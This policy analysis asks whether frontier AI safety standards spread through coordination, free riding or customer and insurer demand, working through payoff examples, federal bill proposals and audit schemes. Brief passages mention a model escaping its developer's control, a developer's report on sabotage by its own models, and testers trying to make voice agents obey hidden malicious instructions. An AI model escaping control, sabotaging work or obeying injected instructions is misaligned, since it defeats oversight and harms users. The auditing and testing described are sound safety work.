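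Cihon only partly supports the idea that AI safety standards need a critical mass. Among the AI standards then under development, he classed common terminology and a face recognition benchmark as network standards, but certification for transparency and bias as one that needs enforcement. By the same logic, an evaluation protocol or an incident-reporting format would mostly need enough early adopters, while an audit standard would need someone to enforce it. He also thought safety rules for basic AI research were unlikely to develop without a concerted effort, because they were so far from anything a customer buys.

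In 2019, the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from the standards committees. Cihon urged them to take part and to train people for this work. He also suggested that researchers develop some standards independently and hand them to an international body later. He had some evidence that firms will pay for a voluntary standard when it brings them a reward. By 2017, the environmental management standard ISO 14001 had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. But those firms gained a better reputation with regulators, a benefit that a single firm can get without waiting for its rivals.

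Keivan Navaie makes the argument more directly in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). He proposes a code of research practice that would require, among other things, independent attempts to refute important safety claims. None of the ten papers in his pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. A laboratory that adopted the code alone would bear the burden while its rivals moved faster, which Navaie calls "a classic coordination failure."

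The pilot is small, and Navaie coded it himself. It shows that independent checking is rare, but not that laboratories are waiting for each other to begin. If a laboratory would still gain by dropping the code after all its rivals had adopted it, getting everyone to join once would not solve the problem.

Navaie's remedies do not rely on a critical mass. Conferences and journals could require the checks as a condition of publication. Funders could spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims. Regulators and government buyers could ask for the same evidence. In the ten-developer example, these measures would raise the benefit of 4 or lower the cost of 10, so a developer would need fewer partners, or none. Navaie accepts that a laboratory competing purely on capability would still face some disadvantage.

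### When waiting for others makes sense

Whether developers face this kind of problem may depend on how dangerous they think it is to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two players each choose to develop either always safely or always unsafely. Two safe players earn 59 each, but a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. An unsafe player who avoids disaster earns 121.6 against a safe player and 68 against another unsafe one.

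If the chance of disaster is 70%, a player facing a safe opponent earns about 59 on average by being safe and 36 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe opponent, the player earns about 5.4 by being safe and 20 by being unsafe. Each player does better by matching the other, so the game has two stable outcomes, both safe or both unsafe, like the example with ten developers.

This happens only when the chance of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. Whatever the other player does, unsafe development is the better choice below that range and safe development is the better choice above it. The exact limits depend on the game's payoffs and can't be used to estimate what real developers face. Still, a company would have to think recklessness very dangerous to itself to give up a large lead merely because its rival had done so. Adopting a common test is a much smaller sacrifice, so it is more believable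 that developers are only waiting for each other when the standard is an evaluation protocol than when it is a general slowdown.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a general slowdown so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. It also describes an obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. The leaders' statements are consistent with each being willing to slow down if the others did, but they are weak evidence of it, because a leader gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown that nobody has agreed to.

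Support for a binding rule would be a better sign. In the ten-developer example, every developer would welcome a law requiring all ten to adopt the protocol, because each would gain 3. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that compulsory insurance for frontier developers might increase their own profits if it prevented an accident that turned the public against the whole industry. Distrust, antitrust law and different views of the risk make it hard for firms to reach the same result by themselves.

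### Antitrust law and joint promises

In the example, the developers could solve the problem by each promising to join if six others did, but real developers may worry that such a promise is illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of this law may discourage even harmless cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

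The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. A contract to pause development looks like an agreement to restrict output, which courts ordinarily condemn without weighing its benefits. Courts treat organizations that develop standards more favorably, weighing the good and bad effects of their actions. Felstead wants regulators to publish guidance and Congress to consider safe harbors, which would protect specified forms of cooperation, including joint testing, common technical standards, and sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

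The law has not prevented all joint work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Like Rohlfs's pair of telephone users, the two companies could learn something from the exercise without anyone else taking part. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise did not create a common protocol. The models were also already public, so it provides little evidence about whether developers would share results before a release.

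### Too many standards to choose from

Developers could also fail to reach a critical mass by splitting between standards. If five of the ten developers adopt one evaluation protocol and five adopt another, and nobody can compare the results, each developer has only four partners. Each then receives a benefit of 8, for a net loss of 2. All ten developers abandon their protocols, even though they were all willing to adopt one. The research company with two incompatible video systems had a similar problem, although one of its systems survived.

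*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a crowded field in which firms are unsure which AI rules and standards to follow, and cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. Most of these presumably have nothing to do with testing frontier models, so frontier developers have fewer to choose from than that number suggests, though even two competing standards could divide them.

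*Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (2025), a shorter article by the same authors, recommends agreeing on definitions and measurements early, before incompatible systems become established. Its best example is the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, where delegates from twenty nations agreed on common standards while the telegraph was still spreading. The article also recommends that AI standards include ways to check compliance, because cooperation over telegraph cables broke down when the First World War destroyed the trust it depended on.

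The telegraph is an imperfect analogy for AI safety standards because a safety test can help a developer find faults even if no rival runs the same test, whereas a telegraph message that cannot cross a border has failed at its main purpose. A split between standards does less harm the more each standard helps a developer who uses it alone.

### Signs that partial adoption can last

If shared safety standards had a strict critical mass, small groups of members would tend to break up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some evidence against this. It finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though with limited evidence of how well these work over time. Some developers evidently find it worthwhile to begin before everyone has joined, unless the measures demand so little that adopting them hardly tests the critical mass claim.

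External checks can also help a company whose rivals refuse them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. The paper argues that auditing brings some benefits when only some developers take part, but that the full benefits need wide participation. This seems closer to the ten-developer example, in which the standard has some value from the start, than to the Picturephone.

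The reduction in risk may be gradual too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a case in which one laboratory alone adopts the safety share that all the competing laboratories would choose if they coordinated. Its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit it would get if the rule applied to everyone.

Real developers also differ from one another more than the ten in the example do. One that gets a benefit of 10 from the tests alone would adopt the standard without partners. Another that needs only one partner could then join, followed by a third that needs two. A standard can grow this way without anyone organizing a large group, but growth stops if the next developer needs more partners than have already joined.

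### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that many products have network effects, but in a 1990s paper they argued that economists had "greatly overstated" how often these effects make markets fail. The effects cause a problem only if people leave a possible gain unused, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought owners and customers usually have ways to capture it.

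A network's owner has a reason to care about its size, because each new customer makes the service more valuable to the others, who will then pay more for it. The owner can therefore charge a new customer less than it costs to serve them and recover the difference from the rest. In the simple model that Liebowitz and Margolis use, the network's most profitable size is also the best one for society.

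Customers can also agree among themselves to buy compatible machines, without having to persuade a fifth of the population. Most people call only a small number of others, so a family can ask its relatives to buy the same kind of machine, and companies that do a lot of business together can agree on the same equipment.

This objection somewhat weakens the usual account of the Picturephone. AT&T owned the network and could have charged early customers less to get the service started. If it had good reason to do so and the service still failed, perhaps the Picturephone wasn't worth what it cost. But an owner with a reason to solve the start-up problem can still misjudge it. AT&T was so confident of demand that it might not have seen why it should start with a price of $2.

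The argument about owners works less well for AI safety standards. Nobody collects fees that rise as more developers adopt an evaluation protocol, so nobody can expect to recover the cost of recruiting the first few. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that a network without an owner can end up too small, and that people can fail to coordinate even after accounting for how their choices affect each other.

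Their argument about private arrangements is harder to answer. There are few frontier developers, and they already know one another. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where members can share safety information. It should be much easier for six companies that can meet in one room to adopt a common test than for thousands of strangers to buy video telephones.

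The best reply is that developers who can talk to each other may still be unable to make promises that the others believe. A developer may doubt that its rivals will report bad results honestly, or may fear that a firm agreement will bring an antitrust case. Rohlfs was right that small groups can struggle to act together, but their obstacles are specific enough to look for. If the developers had legal protection and could check each other's results, but still did not adopt a common standard, a lack of other members would no longer be a good explanation.

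## The view that developers gain by staying out, so rules must bring them in

A company that didn't rent a Picturephone got nothing from the network, however many other firms subscribed. But a developer may benefit from a safety scheme without joining it. If the members publish the faults they find in their models, an outsider can look for the same faults in its own. If the scheme makes people trust AI more, they will also trust the outsider's products somewhat more.

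On this view, developers can free ride, benefiting from others' participation without taking part themselves. The ten-developer example in the previous section left this out by assuming that only members benefit when others join. If outsiders benefit too, a developer may prefer to stay out even when all its rivals have joined. People who think AI safety standards work this way usually conclude that developers will join only if rules require them to.

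### The ten developers with free riding

A developer that joins still gives up 10, and gains 4 from its own tests and 1 for each other member. But if everything the members learn becomes public, an outsider also gains 1 for each member.

When nine developers have joined, the tenth gets 4 + 9 − 10 = 3 by joining and 9 by staying out, so only a penalty above 6 would make it join.

Each of the other nine would also gain 6 by leaving, so members would keep leaving until none remained and every developer got 0, although all ten would rather have the 3. The first to leave gains 6, but the other nine lose 1 each, so the group as a whole loses 3.

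In practice, outsiders may receive only part of the shared benefit. Let *s* be the share they receive and *n* the number of other members. A developer gets *n* − 6 by joining and *sn* by staying out, so it is willing to join if:

*n*(1 − *s*) ≥ 6

The table shows how much better off a developer is if it joins than if it stays out.

| Other members | Outsiders receive nothing | Outsiders receive a third | Outsiders receive two thirds | Outsiders receive everything |
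|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

When outsiders receive nothing, as in the original example, six members are enough to make joining worthwhile. When they receive a third, the tenth developer only breaks even by joining after the other nine. When they receive more than a third, joining isn't worthwhile for the tenth developer even then.

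Recruiting more members solves a coordination problem because each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. A sponsor can cover the early members' losses and stop once enough have joined. But if outsiders receive all of the benefit that members do, new members don't affect anyone's choice. If outsiders receive two thirds of it, each new member makes joining more attractive, but never enough to make it worthwhile. In both cases, members would start to leave as soon as the sponsor stopped paying.

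A penalty above 6 for staying out makes joining the better choice whatever the others do, so no developer has to wait for others to join. A smaller penalty can sometimes keep developers in a scheme without being enough to start one. For example, when outsiders receive two thirds, a penalty of 4 keeps all ten developers in, but the first to join alone would still lose more than the penalty.

The developers could also sign a contract under which the scheme starts only if all ten agree. A developer that refused would then gain 0 instead of 9, so each should sign. But if one refused anyway, the other nine would still gain 2 each by signing a new contract without it. A developer that expected this could refuse and gain 9.

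Members could instead keep more of the benefit by sharing detailed test results only with each other. This may work for technical lessons, but it can't work for public trust, and it would keep those lessons from outside researchers and smaller companies.

### The cost of going first

A developer can gain by staying out even if it learns nothing from the members, because the members' tests may slow them down. Suppose outsiders receive none of the shared benefit, but the tenth developer can win business worth 4 from its slower rivals if it stays out. It would get only 3 by joining.

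*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this could turn into a race. A company cuts its safety work to move faster, which improves its chance of finishing first and worsens everyone else's. Its rivals then cut their own safety work to catch up. The companies end up in about the same positions as if they had all been careful, but with more dangerous systems.

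The argument depends on how much a company gains by being first to market. Askell and her coauthors, writing from OpenAI, assumed at least a moderate advantage but admitted that there may be none, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also asked why drug companies, which gain from speed too, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, industry rules, lawsuits and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the seller. This supports the case for rules, though laws aren't the only thing that could help.

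Askell and colleagues called the race a "collective action problem" in a broad sense. In the definition they started from, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. They required only that each party do better by not cooperating given what it expects the others to do, which also covers a developer that stays out because it expects everyone else to stay out. But they thought the race had only one stable outcome, in which every company cuts its safety work. The original example of ten developers had two stable outcomes, so the race is closer to free riding.

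Two of the five conditions they listed for cooperation are that a company has little to lose if it cooperates and the others don't, and little to gain if it holds back while the others cooperate. A sponsor's guarantee can cover the loss, but it doesn't reduce the gain from holding back.

Navaie uses the term "first-mover disadvantage" for what a laboratory loses by adopting his code of research practice before its rivals do. A faster rival may win funding, staff and customers in the meantime. But a laboratory could lose by going first in either a coordination problem or a free-rider problem, so the disadvantage alone doesn't show which one developers face.

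Navaie's proposed requirement for conferences would help in both cases, because rejecting a paper that lacks independent checks is in effect a penalty. He also wants a lottery to decide which important claims outsiders will verify, so that a laboratory can't avoid verification by presenting its strongest claims as minor. The penalty has to be larger when offenders are less likely to be caught. If staying out saves a developer 6 and inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to be above 24.

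### What the "coordination gap" is

Despite its title, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) mainly describes a free-rider problem. The paper is about preparing for cases where precautions fail and a model causes serious harm. Everyone benefits if companies and governments are ready, but the burden falls on whoever slows down development or pays for emergency capacity that may go unused. Mengesha says this preparation has "the classic structure of a public good" and expects companies to provide too little of it.

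Mengesha also describes a coordination problem. Each company is less willing to prepare for an emergency because it doesn't know how its rivals would respond. The paper cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

The proposed remedy includes measures for each problem. A public authority would keep a registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies file plans for specified emergencies, so that each can see what the others intend. To discourage free riding, companies might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised, and those with better plans might get easier access to government contracts. The paper is a conceptual argument, so it can't show which problem is larger among real developers.

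Anthropic has said that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without them. Mengesha criticizes this as a relaxation of Anthropic's commitments, but it is also some evidence of a coordination problem. A pure free rider would want to drop its safeguards even if its rivals kept theirs, whereas this condition fits a company that is willing to keep them as long as others do. The evidence is weak, since a company can write such a condition without having faced the choice.

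### Gates and Clegg on self-regulation

In September 2026, two well-known technology industry figures argued that developers cannot be left to regulate themselves. Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, told a conference in Amsterdam that AI companies could not go on "marking your own homework" for another ten or twenty years (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). Three days later, NBC broadcast an interview in which Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates called for legislation and said, "No one thinks self-regulation is enough" (Reuters, 2026, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*).

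Gates was exaggerating a little. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies were then planning a standards body of their own without government oversight, although they had first wanted the government involved.

Clegg's reasoning is more relevant to free riding. He pointed to canceled data center projects in the United States as a sign of public anger, and said the anger would get worse without basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody. A town that turns against data centers is unlikely to make an exception for the most careful developer. If so, preventing a backlash benefits every developer, including those that didn't help. Clegg didn't make this argument about free riding, and he didn't think the standards had to include tests before release.

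Gates wanted politicians and law enforcement to help decide on safeguards and monitoring, which would then be compulsory. He didn't object to a federal power to shut models down but thought it would not be enough alone. Neither man offered evidence that developers would abandon a voluntary scheme. Their remarks show that some people who know the industry well supported compulsion, but not that voluntary standards fall short because of free riding.

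### Three federal proposals

In 2026, three proposals for a federal law would each have required some outside checking. OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was the main AI safety bill before Congress by October. On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers.

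OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has the longest list of duties. Developers would evaluate their models for severe risks, publish their safety policies, report critical incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would also need an evaluation there before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

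The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, much prefers the FRONTIER Act, partly because it sets requirements for the evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. They would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

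Anthropic's draft would also make it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not also tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

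| Proposal | What it would compel | Stopping a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Risk evaluations, published safety policies, incident reports, yearly audits and eventually a federal evaluation | CAISI could not block it | Overrides laws on the same frontier safety risks |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessment by evaluators who meet set requirements | Easier than under Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim | Overrides laws aimed at frontier AI, but not child-safety laws |
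| Anthropic's draft | Assessment by evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce would need a federal court order | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Any of these laws could stop the tenth developer from staying out, but might not stop it from doing the work badly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Suppose an empty audit costs 2 and teaches the developer nothing. If outsiders and careless members both receive the whole shared benefit, the tenth developer gets 9 − 2 = 7 from an empty audit and 3 from a real one, so it would obey the law and still free ride.

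OpenAI's blueprint deals with this better, because CAISI would set standards for technical assessments and certify the assessors. CAISI would have no power to block releases, but that matters less for free riding than the penalty for skipping the evaluation. OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" without suggesting an amount, and developers would save money by staying out if the fine were smaller than the cost of complying. Developers could also release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so the compulsory evaluation could become optional in practice if Congress gave CAISI too little money.

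California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. A single national law that replaced them would spare developers from satisfying several sets of rules, but if it were weaker, some developers would have more freedom to stay out than they do now. Calvin thought Anthropic's draft would probably make it harder to get a court to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

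Anthropic said that its draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, added that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted Congress to pass. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but is not reassured, because lawmakers naturally take a company's draft bill as what the company is asking for.

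Even free riders might support a binding rule, since in the example each gets 3 if membership is compulsory and 0 if there is no scheme. A company might also want a mild federal law because it would replace stricter state laws. Hashim suspects Anthropic of something like this. He thinks its draft puts its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Support for a law is therefore weak evidence of which problem developers face, though the previous section treated it as a sign that they would join if their rivals did.

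### A law can lock in a poor standard

A penalty makes developers follow a standard whether or not the standard is good. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase the danger to the public, and that regulators would need a detailed understanding of AI to avoid this. Clegg gave the European Union's AI Act as an example, calling it a "dog's dinner." The European Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers then added rules for the new systems to a bill written for older ones.

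Congress could reduce this risk by requiring participation and letting an expert body revise the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to update its standards as the technology changes. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any improvement would need a new act of Congress.

Overriding state laws makes a mistake in federal law harder to correct. OpenAI praises the states as "laboratories" whose laws produced the ideas for its blueprint, but it would end their experiments with frontier safety rules once a federal law was in place. If Congress chose a poor test, no state could require a better one and show that it worked.

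### A law stops at the border

A national law also can't compel developers in other countries. Suppose outsiders receive the whole shared benefit, and seven of the ten developers are in a country that makes joining compulsory. Those seven break even, while the three abroad gain 7 each without joining. If the law covers eight developers, they gain 1 each and the two abroad gain 8 each. The government might still think the law worthwhile, because these figures leave out the benefit to the public.

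Developers covered by the law might also move. Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies could generally relocate easily, and that countries might compete for them by offering looser rules. Moving seems harder for a company tied to large data centers, but it could still build its next one elsewhere. According to Reuters, President Trump and other opponents of new rules also object that restrictions on American companies would give China the advantage. Gates replied that safeguards wouldn't slow the industry dramatically.

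If he is right, joining costs little and the objection is much weaker. In the example, if the cost were 4 instead of 10, a developer would gain nothing by staying out, because its own tests would be worth the cost. The border matters more for demanding rules, such as those that could delay a release by months.

A government can reach some foreign developers by applying its law to every model sold in the country, but it can't easily control what they do elsewhere. Britain plans to push for a global AI rulebook during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). Mengesha considers uniform global rules with binding enforcement unrealistic for now, and recommends starting with compatible national schemes that could join up later. This could work well for countries that are only waiting for each other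 to act, but a country that benefits from its neighbors' rules would still have a reason not to pass its own.

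## The view that customers and insurers decide, tested on audit standards

Picturephone subscribers gained mainly from one another, but an AI developer that adopts a safety standard may also gain from people outside its industry. If a bank buys only from developers that have passed an outside audit, a developer has a reason to pass one even if none of its rivals has. On this view, a standard spreads when customers, insurers or other outsiders reward developers for adopting it, even if few have done so.

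In the example of ten developers, joining costs 10 and a developer gains 4 from its own tests, so it needs six other members to break even. If membership also wins it contracts worth 3, it needs only three other members, and if the contracts are worth 6, it needs none.

An outside reward also reduces free riding, because only members receive it. The table shows how many other members a developer needs before joining is worthwhile, depending on how much of the members' shared benefit reaches non-members.

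| Outside reward | Non-members receive nothing | Non-members receive a third | Non-members receive two thirds | Non-members receive everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Never worthwhile |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward of 6 has the same effect as a penalty of 6 and doesn't require a law. But developers might drop an audit as soon as customers lost interest and stopped rewarding it.

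### The case for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) make a general case for governing AI this way. They want voluntary standards, written in open meetings of companies, academics and public-interest groups, to cover most of what others would leave to regulators. Companies would choose among competing standards, and the better ones would tend to win. Wi-Fi, for example, beat Bluetooth as the main way of connecting devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range, though many people had expected Bluetooth to win.

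Mueller and Yoo also think AI depends less on global uniformity than the internet does. A developer can build a system to meet one country's requirements without affecting systems elsewhere. If Mueller and Yoo are right, AI standards have a weaker network effect than communications standards, and a developer has less reason to wait for others.

They admit that some standards cost a company money and bring it no immediate benefit. Their example is a standard for reducing bias, but many safety standards probably have the same problem. They expect the threat of regulation, the risk of being sued, and public opinion to make up for this, and their argument doesn't involve insurers.

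The threat of regulation is the weakest of these reasons for any one developer to join. If most developers adopt a good standard and Congress decides no law is needed, a developer that stayed out escapes the law too.

Lawsuits are different because a court deals with one company at a time. Only a developer that had followed a widely accepted standard could cite that as evidence of reasonable care. Public opinion can also single out a company. Mueller and Yoo think a developer would face a backlash if it chose a lax standard over a stricter one with broad support. Advocacy groups and journalists will compare audit standards even though most people never will, as Anthropic found when its draft bill leaked.

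### What an audit standard has to settle

Suppose a developer hires an outside auditor to check its safety practices before it releases a model. The two have to agree on several things, and a standard settles them in advance so that the developer can't negotiate an easy audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes these choices in detail.

They begin with scope, meaning which risks the auditor will examine and in which parts of the company. The paper recommends covering deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It also recommends auditing the whole company. An auditor who examines only the public version of a model could correctly find it safe and never learn about a more dangerous version that only employees use.

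The next choice is how much access the auditor gets. An auditor who can only type questions into the public product learns little more than a customer would. To find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, the auditor needs a version without them. Checking whether managers followed the company's own rules requires internal records and interviews with staff.

The auditor then needs criteria for deciding whether what it finds is good enough. It could check only that the developer kept its own promises, but a developer that promised very little would pass easily. The alternative is a common threshold, but in January 2026 no generally accepted criteria were detailed enough for frontier AI.

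The standard also has to specify who may do the audit. Few people understand both AI and biological weapons, so a lead auditor may have to bring in specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that the audit fee not depend on the result.

Finally, the developer and auditor must decide what to publish. The paper suggests giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to the public, with the auditor confirming that the summary is fair. The report should also list what would make it out of date, because a developer can change a model or switch off a filter within days of the audit.

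### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures a company follows to develop or use AI responsibly. The standard is for any organization that provides or uses products with AI in them, according to the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), so an airport can hold the same certificate as a frontier developer.

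Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced certification for four named services in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings against it. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and calls it the first, but AWS had announced its own two months earlier. Google Cloud and Microsoft also have certificates. KPMG Canada (2026), an accounting and consulting firm that uses AI and advises others on it, announced one in August 2026.

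The total number of ISO/IEC 42001 holders is less clear. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) has no line for that standard, though it counts 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard.

Demand seems to come from customers. AI CERTs, a company whose blog covers certification, reports that cloud customers now ask new suppliers for proof of compliance. It also cites Deloitte analysts who say companies seek certification mainly to stand out from competitors. If so, a certificate is worth most to a supplier when few rivals have one, which is the opposite of a network effect. Once most rivals have one, a supplier may need it just to be considered.

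Certificates typically last three years, with an annual check. Early holders got theirs before ISO and IEC published specific requirements for the auditors in 2025. Those requirements, ISO/IEC 42006, are meant to make audits more consistent (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

Mueller and Yoo support private standards but criticize how ISO and IEC write them. Independent experts can take part only through national bodies. Reading ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, or about $250 in July 2025. A developer can easily afford that, but the price may stop a member of the public from finding out what a certificate means.

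### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as answering a company's customer calls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, owns the standard and also sells insurance. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make a company take particular steps before it is certified.

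In his case for insurance, Kvist says a risk manager at a large bank has to approve or reject an AI agent without much data on how often such agents go wrong. He argues that an insurer can judge the risk better than any one company's head of security because it sees many companies' agents. TBPN Digest summarized his argument in *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (February 2026).

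The AI voice company ElevenLabs received that first policy after its agents passed AIUC-1, which then had 50 requirements. Testers tried to make the agents state falsehoods or obey malicious instructions hidden in their input, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent and also holds the certificate, explains in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a company that passes also gets a badge for its website and sales material. Neither ElevenLabs nor Fin is a frontier developer.

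In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) began offering a joint certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of security report. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) presents it as a way to help accounting firms choose AI tools.

Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, makes the strongest claim for insurance. Just after AIUC raised $40 million, Neely, who advises companies on AI, wrote that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one." This is an exaggeration, since ElevenLabs already had more than three million agents in use when it announced its insurance. Insurance may help persuade a cautious bank to use an agent, but many customers evidently started using agents without it.

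### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit designed specifically for frontier developers. The auditor takes less on trust at each successive level. Its cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for levels 3 and 4 assume heavy investment in new methods.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
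| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | Versions without safeguards, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Every model and any decision the auditor wants to examine | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Level 3 access plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

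A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would probably not notice if the company were hiding something. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor has to assume the company may be cheating, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. It counts a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic had written a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models and asked METR to check the report. Anthropic's request shows that a developer will sometimes invite outside scrutiny of a severe risk, but not that a customer or insurer wanted it.

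The three schemes differ most in whether anybody outside the industry is asking for them.

| Scheme | What the auditor checks | Who asks for it | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Cloud customers | AWS (November 2024), Anthropic (January 2025), KPMG Canada (August 2026) |
| AIUC-1 | Security and reliability of an AI agent | Insurers and corporate buyers | ElevenLabs (by February 2026), Fin |
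| Four assurance levels | Safety and security of a frontier developer | No regular buyers yet | METR's review for Anthropic |

### What buyers and insurers want to know

SOC 2 is the best precedent for the view that outside demand is enough. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. Sales of cloud software to large companies sped up once suppliers could show these reports, according to whyyoushouldjoin's *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. That post promotes AIUC to job seekers, so it is not a neutral source. But *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes SOC 2 as mature and widely adopted, and some leading AI developers already have SOC 2 audits.

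A software supplier with a SOC 2 report can win a sale whether or not its rivals have one. But it needs enough customers to accept the same report, or it will have to answer a different list of questions for each one. So an audit standard that relies on outside rewards can still have a start-up problem, but among buyers instead of developers. John Bautista, a lawyer who helped create AIUC-1, told Fortune that companies need "one clear standard."

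Customers have a stronger reason to ask for a SOC 2 audit than for an audit of severe AI risks. A customer suffers if a supplier leaks its data, so it has good reason to ask about security before it signs a contract. But if a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to the developer. A bank that uses the same model to summarize documents gains little from paying extra for one that is harder to misuse in this way.

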